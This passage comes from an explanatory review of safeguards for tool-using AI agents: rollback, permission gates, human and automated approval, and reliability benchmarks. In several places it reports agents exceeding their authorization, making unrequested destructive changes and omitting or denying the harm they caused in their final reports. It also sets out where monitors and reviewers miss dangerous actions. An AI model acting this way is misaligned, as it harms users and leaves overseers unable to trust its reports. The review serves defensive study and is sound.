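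POLAR is more specific than a declared label, because it names the recovery steps and takes the current records into account. But it relies on a handwritten list too, and it doesn't test the recovery steps. If the list included a rule that moving Git back one commit always reverses a commit, POLAR would be wrong in the same way as the R1 label. Labels are simpler to write, and an R2 or R3 label sends the call to a person, whereas the version of POLAR in the main tests refused such calls outright. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same tasks.

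### Staging, commit, rollback and compensation

A harness can also delay the effects of several calls until it knows that the whole job has worked. Databases have long done this with transactions, in which either all the changes take effect or none do. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to agents. Suppose the shop's agent has to book a courier pickup, write a note in a local file and email the customer.

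In the first stage, called staging, Atomix books the pickup immediately, because the shop can cancel it, but holds back the note and the email. It reports the email to the agent as queued. When all the calls have returned, the harness seals the transaction so that the agent can't add to it.

Atomix then checks that no earlier job is still working on the same records and that nothing the agent read has changed. If both checks pass, it commits by writing the note, sending the email and treating the pickup as final.

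If something fails before the commit, Atomix discards the note and the email, which have had no effect yet. The pickup has already been booked, so Atomix compensates by cancelling it, but the courier has still seen the booking and may charge a fee. When several actions need compensation, Atomix starts with the latest, since later ones may depend on earlier ones.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 jobs that failed or became invalid before their email should have gone out:

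| Method | Emails sent anyway |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and repeat the calls | 200 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

In a separate test, every method delivered all 500 valid emails. Two older transaction methods also stopped every invalid email, but they needed about 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The wrong-class result shows that Atomix depends on correct labels. If a programmer marks email as reversible, Atomix sends it immediately.

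In another test, each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix completed 17 of 30 retail tasks without leaving stray changes, effectively tied with restoring a checkpoint, which completed 16. No other method completed more than two. Atomix added about 7 microseconds per step, which is negligible next to a model pass of several seconds.

The delay to held actions matters more, because the agent doesn't learn whether an email bounced until after the commit and so can't use that result in the same transaction. If a transaction contains two held actions, the first may go out before the second fails. Atomix also doesn't check whether an action is correct. In one test, it committed all 22 invalid changes, and it committed none after the researchers added a separate check.

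*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions before committing them. The system makes file changes in a private copy, holds outgoing messages in an outbox and records which results each action used. Suppose an agent reads a log containing a password, summarizes it and posts the summary to a chat channel. Each call looks normal, but Cordon can trace the message back to the password and block it before the commit. It can also reject a cleanup command that would delete too many files.

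Cordon stopped all 45 risky jobs in the main test, while imitations of existing defenses, such as sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14. Chen and colleagues built these jobs around dangers that Cordon was designed to detect, so the result is weak evidence of how well it handles other dangers. Cordon also can't roll back changes made by tools that bypass it.

Chen and colleagues report that Cordon made jobs 25% to 28% faster, not counting time spent waiting for approval. With the wait included, the average job time rose from 25.55 seconds to 31.35 when every request was approved. It fell to 23.64 when every request was rejected, partly because the jobs ended early. On two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it, but the researchers don't give times for those tasks.

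### The cost of snapshots

A snapshot saves the state of the agent's environment so that the harness can return to it. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured how long this takes in two systems that save a whole virtual machine, including its memory, and in one that copies only the files:

| System | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1.07 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 seconds | 0.64 seconds |
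| Copy the files and repeat earlier actions | Not given | 14.2 seconds |

The agent waits while the harness saves a snapshot. With E2B, saving one before each of 30 calls would add 32 seconds, but saving one only before the five calls that change files would add about 5 seconds. Copying the files took 4% of the 14.2 seconds, and most of the rest was spent restarting the agent and repeating its actions. Repeating actions is also how the checkpoint method in the Atomix test sent 200 unwanted emails.

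Cordon copies the working folder before running a command and rolls back by discarding a private copy, which took a median of 4.17 milliseconds. The delay before a command grows with the size of the folder. Cordon's own bookkeeping took 22% to 23% of the running time, excluding approval waits. A Git command that restores files took 11 milliseconds but left a median of 73 differences, including new, untracked files. The agent could continue its task in all 15 trials with Cordon and in none with that Git command.

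The storage needed depends on what the harness saves. Thirty complete copies of a 2 GB folder take 60 GB, while one complete copy and 30 sets of 10 MB changes take 2.3 GB. Atomix's log needs only about 75 bytes per entry, but it records actions and can't replace a lost file. The copies also have to be stored where the agent can't delete them, unlike the Git history in Craig's project.

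## When should a call wait for a check or a person's approval?

Restoring a snapshot doesn't reverse a payment, so a shop has to catch a wrong payment before the agent sends it. But checking every call would spend time and money on thousands that were fine.

Suppose a call is wrong with probability *p*, and a wrong call loses *L*. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. A check costs *c* and misses a share *r* of wrong calls, so with the check the shop pays *c* and still loses *rpL* on average. The check pays when

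*p* × *L* × (1 − *r*) > *c*

Suppose the shop's agent also pays suppliers. One payment in 10,000 is wrong, each wrong payment loses $50,000, and a check takes a minute of an employee's time, worth $1. Without the check, the expected loss is $5 per payment. A reviewer who misses 20% of wrong payments saves $4 per check. A reviewer who approves by habit and misses 90% saves only $0.50, so the shop loses 50 cents on every check. The check saves more than it costs only if the reviewer misses fewer than 80% of wrong payments.

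Checks also block good calls. If a check blocks a share *f* of them and each mistaken block costs *B*, the condition becomes

*p* × *L* × (1 − *r*) > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

If each mistaken block costs $20 in delay and staff time, the careful reviewer's check saves money as long as it blocks fewer than 15% of good payments. Errors are so rare that nearly all the blocked payments will be good ones. Over 10,000 payments, a check that blocks 1% of good ones stops about 100 good payments and at most one wrong one.

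### Six choices

Acting and checking are not the only options. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, distinguish six. The shop examples are invented:

| Choice | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| Act | Look up an order |
| Verify | Compare a bank account with the supplier's record before paying |
| Try in a sandbox | Run a price update on a copy of the catalog |
| Ask the user | Find out which of two orders the customer wants refunded |
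| Seek approval | Have the finance manager confirm a $50,000 payment |
| Decline | Refuse to pay an account that nobody can confirm |

Whether an agent should check before acting can depend on the stakes, even when its information stays the same. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery address that an agent stored 60 days ago. The agent can reasonably use the address to send printed documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

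Suppose the address is wrong with a probability of 10%, and a wrong address loses the goods, which are worth *L*. A check costs $1, catches 80% of wrong addresses and never rejects a right one. Holding the parcel costs $20 in delay and staff time. The expected costs are

- ship at once: 0.10*L*
- check first, and hold the parcel if the check fails: $1 + 0.08 × $20 + 0.02*L*
- hold the parcel without checking: $20

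Shipping at once is cheapest for goods worth less than about $33, and checking is cheapest from there to $870. Above that, the shop should hold the parcel without running the check, because even a passed check would leave too much risk. Wang and colleagues point out that a check has value only if it can change the decision. It can't for a $10 parcel either, because losing the goods would cost less than holding them, and the shop would ship whatever the result.

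An adaptive gate built on this principle was tested on 640 simulated cases, many of which had outdated memories. It spent 33.9% less on checks than a version with a fixed policy, and neither version let a harmful action through. A gate that ran every available check spent more than either and still let harmful actions through in 23.67% of cases. However, the adaptive gate was very cautious and allowed only 44% of the proposed actions.

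### How CASEL chooses

CASEL estimates a cost for each option and takes the cheapest. The cost of option *m* is

*J*(*m*) = *γₘ* × *p* × *C* + computing cost + cost of people's time

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the call is wrong, *C* is its consequence on a scale from 0 to 1, and *γₘ*, like *r* in the simple rule, is the share of errors that remain after the check.

To estimate *p*, CASEL uses past calls to convert a raw risk score into an error rate. If 5% of past calls with a given score were wrong, *p* is 5%. To estimate the consequence, CASEL starts with a fixed severity for each tool, based on whether it can write data, move money or reach sensitive records. It then adjusts the severity for the size of the call, such as the amount or the number of records. Reversibility determines which options are available. For example, an irreversible payment can't go to a sandbox.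 If the request is unclear, CASEL asks the user first, and if the agent's information is old, CASEL reads that information again.

The following costs use CASEL's standard weights and three invented calls, each with a 20% chance of being wrong:

| Call | Consequence | Act | Verify | Sandbox | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Edit a product page | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 | – |
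| Pay a supplier | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.10 | – | 0.06 |

The lookup runs immediately, the edit goes to a sandbox, and the payment goes to a person for approval. A rule based only on the chance of error would treat all three alike.

Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL in a simulation with 20 series of 6,000 runs, each run consisting of 20 actions. A severe error is a failed action with a consequence of at least 0.45. The last four methods had the same options and the same computing cost:

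| Method | Runs with a severe error | Runs with no error | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Verify every action | 15.5% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Rank by probability of error | 14.8% | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Rank by consequence | 4.4% | 43.5% | 13.8% |
| Rank by probability × consequence | 5.8% | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 47.0% | 8.7% |

Taking consequences into account halved severe errors compared with ranking by probability alone. Multiplying probability by consequence produced slightly fewer severe errors than CASEL, but CASEL sent about 30% fewer actions to people. When CASEL could only verify, severe errors rose to 15.5% of runs, so most of its benefit came from matching the type of check to the action. A running risk budget for each task also increased severe errors, to 11.8% of runs, because it directed scrutiny to harmless actions late in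 the run.

In another test, the requests for 10% of the actions left out something the agent needed to know. Letting CASEL ask the user cut the share of runs with severe errors from 19.1% to 8.4%.

All these results depend on assumed error rates. The simulation assumes that 42% of errors remain after verification, 15% after sandboxing and 4% after a person's approval. Making every check half as effective raised severe errors to 21.0% of runs. The simulated agents were also wrong in roughly 6% of their actions, far more often than in the shop's example, where one payment in 10,000 was wrong.

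### Can agents' confidence supply the probability?

The agent can estimate *p* by stating how confident it is in each call. This works only if its confidence is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of calls with a stated confidence of 90% are right.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research and tests four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Averages over all steps also hid overconfidence late in a run, when an agent may be about to make its final, irreversible call.

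Good calibration on single calls wouldn't be enough to predict how reliable a whole run is, because errors can cluster in certain runs, as irreversible actions do. If each of ten calls has a 95% chance of being right, all ten are right about 60% of the time when errors are independent, but 95% of the time when the errors all fall in the same 5% of runs.

Other studies found large errors in agents' confidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model predicted a 77% success rate after finishing its tasks, but the actual rate was 22%. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search and similar tools tend to make agents overconfident because their results are noisy.

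Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, tested whether confidence helps an agent decide when to step back. They stopped simulated agents at 1,036 decision points and copied the environment to see where each choice would lead. In separate copies, the agent asked the user, searched, made a reversible change or made an irreversible one, where possible, and then continued until it finished. A rule based on stated confidence alone did worse than making the same choice every time, using whichever choice worked best overall. A rule that also considered the drawbacks of each choice did better than that baseline, but only by 0.0024 on a scale where completing the task is worth 1.

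They then trained a small model on these outcomes to choose for the agent. It improved the choice by 0.0092, but using it at nearly every step lowered the agents' overall scores by 0.071. Scores rose by 0.034 when the model handed control back after making the same choice three times in a row, but the agents also took more irreversible actions without the required authorization. The training data was also unstable, as the best choice changed at 345 of 725 decision points when the researchers repeated the trials.

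Training can improve calibration. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for confidence that matched the task's final outcome. In a simulated household environment, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

Even that is far too imprecise for the supplier payments. If a wrong payment loses $50,000, a 99% chance of being right means an expected loss of $500, and a 99.99% chance means $5. The first payment is clearly worth a $1 check by almost any reviewer, but for the second it depends on how careful the reviewer is. No study here shows that an agent can tell these two cases apart.

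The shop could estimate *p* from its own records instead. If 30,000 similar payments contained no errors, the shop could be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000. The agent's confidence might still help rank payments within that group, so people check the most doubtful ones first.

### Do people catch the errors?

The miss rate *r* matters as much as *p*, and for people it can be very high. Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The figure had reached 97% in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most commands are safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, which suggests that they look harder at a few large decisions than at many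 small ones. Some of those rejections will have been about taste rather than safety.

Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one ordinary approval prompt on the screen with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of them. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers rejected only 6 that the check allowed.

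The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is only part of the problem, since they missed about 83% even at the start. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an engineer responsible for a live database might do much better. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it wants customers to use the automated check.

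The testers' miss rate of 86.4% is far above the 4% that CASEL assumes. At the testers' rate, reviewing a supplier payment would save only $0.68. That is less than the $1 cost of a careful minute, although a reflexive click also costs less than $1. For the supplier payment in the CASEL table, approval would then be a worse choice than acting at once, and verification would be the cheapest option.

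Prompts can work better when people understand them and there are few of them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading bank transactions. One group approved every action. A second saw only the actions that a model had picked out. The third first wrote rules saying which kinds of action to allow, forbid or ask about:

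| | Approve everything | Model picks | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Requiring approval for every call blocked the most unrequested actions, which is the best evidence here for frequent prompts. Each prompt took about eight seconds, and the whole session was short. Letting the model choose which calls needed approval removed eight prompts and reduced the share of unrequested actions blocked by less than six percentage points. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions for approval, so a person had approved every one that ran in that group.

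The rules did badly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travelers would welcome.

Unclear prompts make review harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval for everything, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will change. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar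 prompts and skipping reviews when short of time.

Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

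### When more review makes an agent less safe

If each prompt makes people less attentive to the next, asking about a harmless call has a cost that the simple rule leaves out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose reliability after *ℓ* reviews is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *K*))

The reviewer catches everything for the first *K* reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With *K* = 25, it is 50% after 50 reviews.

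Turan applied this to 125 hand-labeled actions, with an LLM scoring the risk of the unclear ones. With *K* = 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review. With *K* = 50, reviewing every action let 39% through, and reviewing only the riskiest 72% let 22% through.

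This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it doesn't show where the best point lies for real people. The assumed reviewer also catches more when exhausted than Anthropic's testers caught at the start, so in practice the limit could come much sooner.

### Automated approval

An automated check doesn't get tired, but it makes both kinds of error. Claude Code's "auto mode" uses a model to review the calls that could do damage, while file reads and ordinary edits inside the project skip the check. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could talk it into a bad decision. A quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders only those calls. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real calls and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted:

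| | Good calls blocked | Overeager calls missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the mistaken blocks but misses more bad calls. For the supplier payments, the extra misses would cost 52 cents per payment, so the second stage would be worthwhile only if a mistaken block cost more than about $6.40. Blocks do little harm in Claude Code because the agent usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks the user.

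The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from only 52 cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history.

In independent tests, vague requests cause automated permission checks to make far more errors. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The checks approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change, and blocked 10% to 37% of the permitted ones. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose, and the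 check let the agent delete a colleague's files.

Stronger models did not reliably help. In 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result, so no check could have known it. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating whose files, and which part of the system, the agent could change. They ran the checks again on the same actions:

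| Agent | Forbidden actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The extra sentence reduced both kinds of error at once, which a stricter threshold can't do. It also helped the agents themselves, which attempted no forbidden actions in 384 new runs that included it. However, the researchers took the sentences from the answer key, and real users will often forget a rule or state it badly.

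An agent should ask when it doesn't know what it is allowed to do, but agents often guess. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), agents with incomplete instructions crossed at least one boundary in 56% to 68% of runs. One question about whose files to delete could replace dozens of approvals, and the user can answer it without understanding the commands.

These studies also show that a check's miss rate varies with the kind of mistake. Claude Code's check caught 89% of clearly dangerous commands but fewer than half of the forbidden actions in the ambiguous tasks. The shop would have to measure *r* on its own agent's mistakes. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

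### Sandboxes and fewer prompts

A sandbox reduces the loss *L* from an error but does not detect the error. If an agent can change only a copy of the catalog, a mistake might cost $500 to repair instead of $50,000. At one error in 10,000 calls, the expected loss per call then falls from $5 to 5 cents, which is less than the cost of a $1 check. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

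Sandboxes take work to set up, and each new tool may need its own settings. They also can't contain a payment or an email.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate that first blocks any call on a list of forbidden actions, then allows any on a list of safe ones, and sends the rest to a person. In the shop, the gate could block payments to accounts that aren't in the supplier records and allow lookups and small refunds that pass the policy check. A manager would then see perhaps five payments a day instead of hundreds of calls. Each approval request should show the supplier, the amount and any recent change of bank account, since those details would reveal a mistake.

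## What evidence would show that a tool interface is reliable?

A shop that lets its agent pay small refunds without review needs to know how often the agent gets them wrong. Test results usually come as an average, such as 90% of tasks completed, but very different agents can have the same average. One might fail on every refund that involves a gift card but no others, so the shop could send gift-card refunds to a person. Another might fail on one refund in ten at random, so the shop couldn't predict which ones to check. The average also counts giving up on a refund the same as paying the wrong customer.

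### Success on every try

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure that tells these two agents apart. Their pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* independent tries, averaged over the tasks. For the agent that fails at random,

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

so it has a 43% chance of handling the same request correctly eight times out of eight. If one task in ten involves a gift card, the other agent's pass^8 is 90%.

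To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task *n* times, with *n* no smaller than *k*, and counts the successes *c*:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Pass^*k*, the chance that *k* tries at a task all succeed, is estimated as the share of all possible sets of *k* recorded tries that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten tries, the estimate for pass^8 is 9/45, or 20%. Estimates for a single task vary a lot, from 2% for eight successes in ten tries to 100% for ten. Over many tasks with a true success rate of 90%, they average 43%, which is the true pass^8.

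Coding benchmarks often report pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. This suits a programmer who can test eight versions of a program and keep one that works. It doesn't suit tasks like refunds, because a shop can't issue the same refund several times and then choose the best attempt.

In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer of an airline or a shop, and the agent has tools and a written policy. Software compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent told the customer the required facts. In 2024, gpt-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the average chance of completing the same task in all of eight attempts, was about 25%. If it had a 61% chance of completing each task, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so gpt-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

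### Current scores and known faults

OpenRouter continuously tests models on the airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*. GPT-5.1 ranked first in the December 3, 2026 snapshot, with 80.0%. The top 20 entries were within 3.3 points of each other, and the standard deviation between runs was typically one to three points, so the order of the top entries is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

The newer banking tasks are harder because agents have to search 698 internal documents for the right procedure. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model completed about 25.5% of them in March 2026. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4%, with a pass^4 of 20.6%, according to the *τ-knowledge* post by Sierra, which created the benchmark and sells customer-service agents. Qwen3.8 Max now ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, with 51.3%.

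Some of the tasks have contained errors. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, dropped 24 of the 50 original airline tasks because an earlier audit had found them faulty. Sierra has corrected many tasks with help from Amazon and Anthropic, according to its *τ³-Bench* announcement. But Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, a Japanese version, still found about 10% of the airline and retail tasks invalid. In one type, the customer has several payment cards and no stated preference, so the agent passes only if it happens to pick the card in the answer key.

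Yano and colleagues also found a serious scoring error. The software treated empty replies and malformed calls as technical faults, and excluded those runs from the average if retries didn't help. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, gave empty replies in half of its airline runs but still scored 93.3%, compared with 28.7% when such runs counted as failures. The strongest models' scores changed much less.

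According to OpenRouter, an agent that does nothing passes any task where the right outcome is a refusal, and an agent that correctly reports a saving of $23,552.50 fails if the checker looks for the text "23553". Scores from different testers are also hard to compare, since changing the model that plays the customer changes the results. Qwen3.5-397B scored 79.5% on OpenRouter's airline test and 86.7% on the one that Yano and colleagues ran in English.

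### Completed tasks with unwanted changes

A check of the final state can miss harm along the way. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, describe this weakness in the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. An agent can delete a file, recreate it and still get full marks, while an agent that asks before deleting fails because the scripted user never answers.

Kovalenko and Redchych ran each of the benchmark's 128 functions and compared the data before and after. Of the 49 functions that changed the data, they classed 24 as destructive, such as those that delete files, send messages or move money. This classification is on the strict side, because it includes any function that at least one of four judges, two of them language models, considered destructive. They then rescored runs by 11 open models. The ranking hardly changed, but the leading model lost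 14.5 points for destructive calls that the task didn't need.

Adding MCP-style hints to the tool definitions made no measurable difference to any of the eight models tested, so a developer shouldn't expect hints to make a model more careful.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks that lists in advance the changes the user has authorized in each task. Any other change, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user wanted to cancel one, counts as a violation. Eleven models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both completed about 88% of their tasks, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek in 23.9%.

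Most of the violations came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's email" when two messages fit. Although instructed to ask in such cases, the models acted without asking in 38.8% of those runs. The headline figure that 12.8% of successful runs included a violation is somewhat misleading, because ambiguous tasks had no goal to meet and automatically counted as successes. On the other tasks, the figure was 4.1%.

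A more capable model isn't necessarily safer. In *LiveClawBench* (2026), the model with the best task scores got 51.3 out of 100 for safety, against 59.5 for the safest one, though the safety test had only 12 cases. In unsafe runs, the agent often did more than the user had asked.

### How many clean runs rule out a rare harm?

Suppose the shop tests its agent 300 times and sees no unsafe call. If the true rate per run is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1%, this is about 5%, so the shop can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. In general, after *n* clean runs,

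upper limit on *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Rabanser and colleagues cite a rate of 1 in 100,000 from the strictest level of an industrial safety standard. Ruling out that rate of unsafe calls takes about 300,000 runs without one. If one unsafe call occurs, it takes about 474,000 runs in total.

Tests on that scale are expensive. OpenRouter's average for GPT-5.1 was $0.39 and 6.2 minutes per airline task, so 300,000 runs would cost about $117,000 and take three and a half years one at a time. Code that enforces a limit, such as a database login that can't delete tables, is much easier to test. The shop would learn more from a few direct checks of the login than from thousands of conversations in which the agent never tried to delete a table.

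The calculation also assumes independent runs, while test tasks are often variations on a few templates. If an agent misreads one refund policy, it may fail every task based on that policy. For *m* runs per template and a correlation *ρ* between the results within a template, a common approximation is

effective number of runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With 300 runs from 30 templates and a correlation of 0.3 between runs from the same template, the shop has the equivalent of about 81 independent runs, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 3.6%. If runs from the same template always turn out alike, it has the equivalent of only 30, and the limit is almost 10%. At a correlation of 0.3, running the same templates ten times as often, for 3,000 runs in total, lowers the limit only from 3.6% to 3.0%, so the money would be better spent on new templates.

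SABENCH's 201 tasks come from 47 templates, so its statistical analysis resamples whole templates. As a result, its estimate that ambiguity raises the violation rate by 30 percentage points has a wide 95% interval, from 10 to 53 points.

### The Princeton reliability tests

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 airline tasks without known errors and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web research and file work. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the requests, changed data formats, injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, and asked the agents how confident they were.

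From these runs they calculated 12 measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Consistency of outcomes, for example, is the average over tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of the five tries that succeeded. It is 1 for a task that the agent always completes and 0 for one that it completes half the time. It is also 1 for a task that the agent always fails, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

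Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Most models handled the injected faults well, but many did worse when the request was reworded without changing its meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Newer models broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. Their tests are too small to rule out such disasters. They ran 26 tasks five times each, so even if none of the 130 runs had a violation, the true violation rate could still be 2.3%, or higher if runs of the same task tend to fail together. The violations were also judged by a language model, which will have made some mistakes.

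### What each kind of evidence can justify

| Evidence | What it can justify | What it can't justify |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Comparing models on the same tasks | A failure rate for the shop's own tools and customers |
| Company's internal test | Trying the company's product | Expecting a gain of the same size elsewhere |
| Controlled interface experiment | Saying that a design change caused a difference | Saying how often the problem occurs in use |
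| Fault injection | Saying how an agent handles particular faults | Saying how common those faults are |
| Production records | Estimating how often known failures occur | Ruling out failures that nobody noticed |

Public benchmarks give little help in choosing an interface. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) points out that safety benchmarks mostly compare models in a fixed environment. Companies do compare interfaces in their own tests, as Anthropic did in its unpublished tests of tool search.

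Controlled experiments such as AFT-Bench give the best evidence of cause and effect. Registering the analysis in advance, as Rai did for the gateway study, keeps researchers from choosing a favorable comparison afterwards.

Fault injection can make failures look far more common than they are. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies its fault rate to each tool step, so at 20% a ten-step task has an 89% chance of at least one fault. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) more realistically bases its mix of faults on incidents found in 1,774 MCP code repositories. It concludes that larger models aren't necessarily better at handling faults. The choice of faults also matters, because an agent can see a timeout but may have no way to notice a plausible wrong answer.

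Production records cover real customers and real tools. The best survey of how companies use them is by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 agents in production or pilot use:

| Finding | Share | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 |
| At most 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 |
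| Response times of minutes or longer are acceptable | 66% | 53 |
| No set of test tasks with known answers | 75% | 20 |

The last row comes from the interviews. Those teams relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests. The percentages are rough, since the 74% figure is based on 31 answers and has a margin of error of about 15 points, and many participants came from the researchers' professional networks. The survey ended in November 2025, so today's agents may have more freedom.

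If people check most of an agent's outputs, a good production record reflects the work of both the agent and its reviewers, so it doesn't justify removing the reviewers. A company would first have to count how many errors they corrected.

An agent's own reports can't replace that count. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated reported incidents in simulated environments and used code to determine the harm. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 18 of 49. Twelve replications didn't reproduce the incident, mostly because the original reports left out what had led the agent to the harmful step.

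### Six models and eight welds

*Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the details of a tool interface can matter. Researchers at the University of Michigan and General Motors gave agents ten tools for reading data from an ultrasonic welding machine. An existing program was already trained to classify the welding tool as new, worn or damaged from sensor signals.

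Five of the six main tasks concerned a list of eight welds, for example finding the one with the most worn tool or the first whose tool was no longer new. The sixth compared two welds. The researchers calculated the right answers from the same program, so any mistake was the agent's and not the program's. Six models attempted each task three times. The researchers then reworded three of the tasks in nine ways each, and measured calls, time and cost on those versions:

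| Model | Correct, main tasks | Correct, reworded tasks | Tool calls | Time | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 of 18 | 80 of 81 | 21.0 | 24.2 s | $0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | 80 of 81 | 19.9 | 41.0 s | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 of 18 | 72 of 81 | 14.6 | 38.6 s | $0.32 |
| o4-mini | 17 of 18 | 69 of 81 | 15.8 | 28.3 s | $0.05 |
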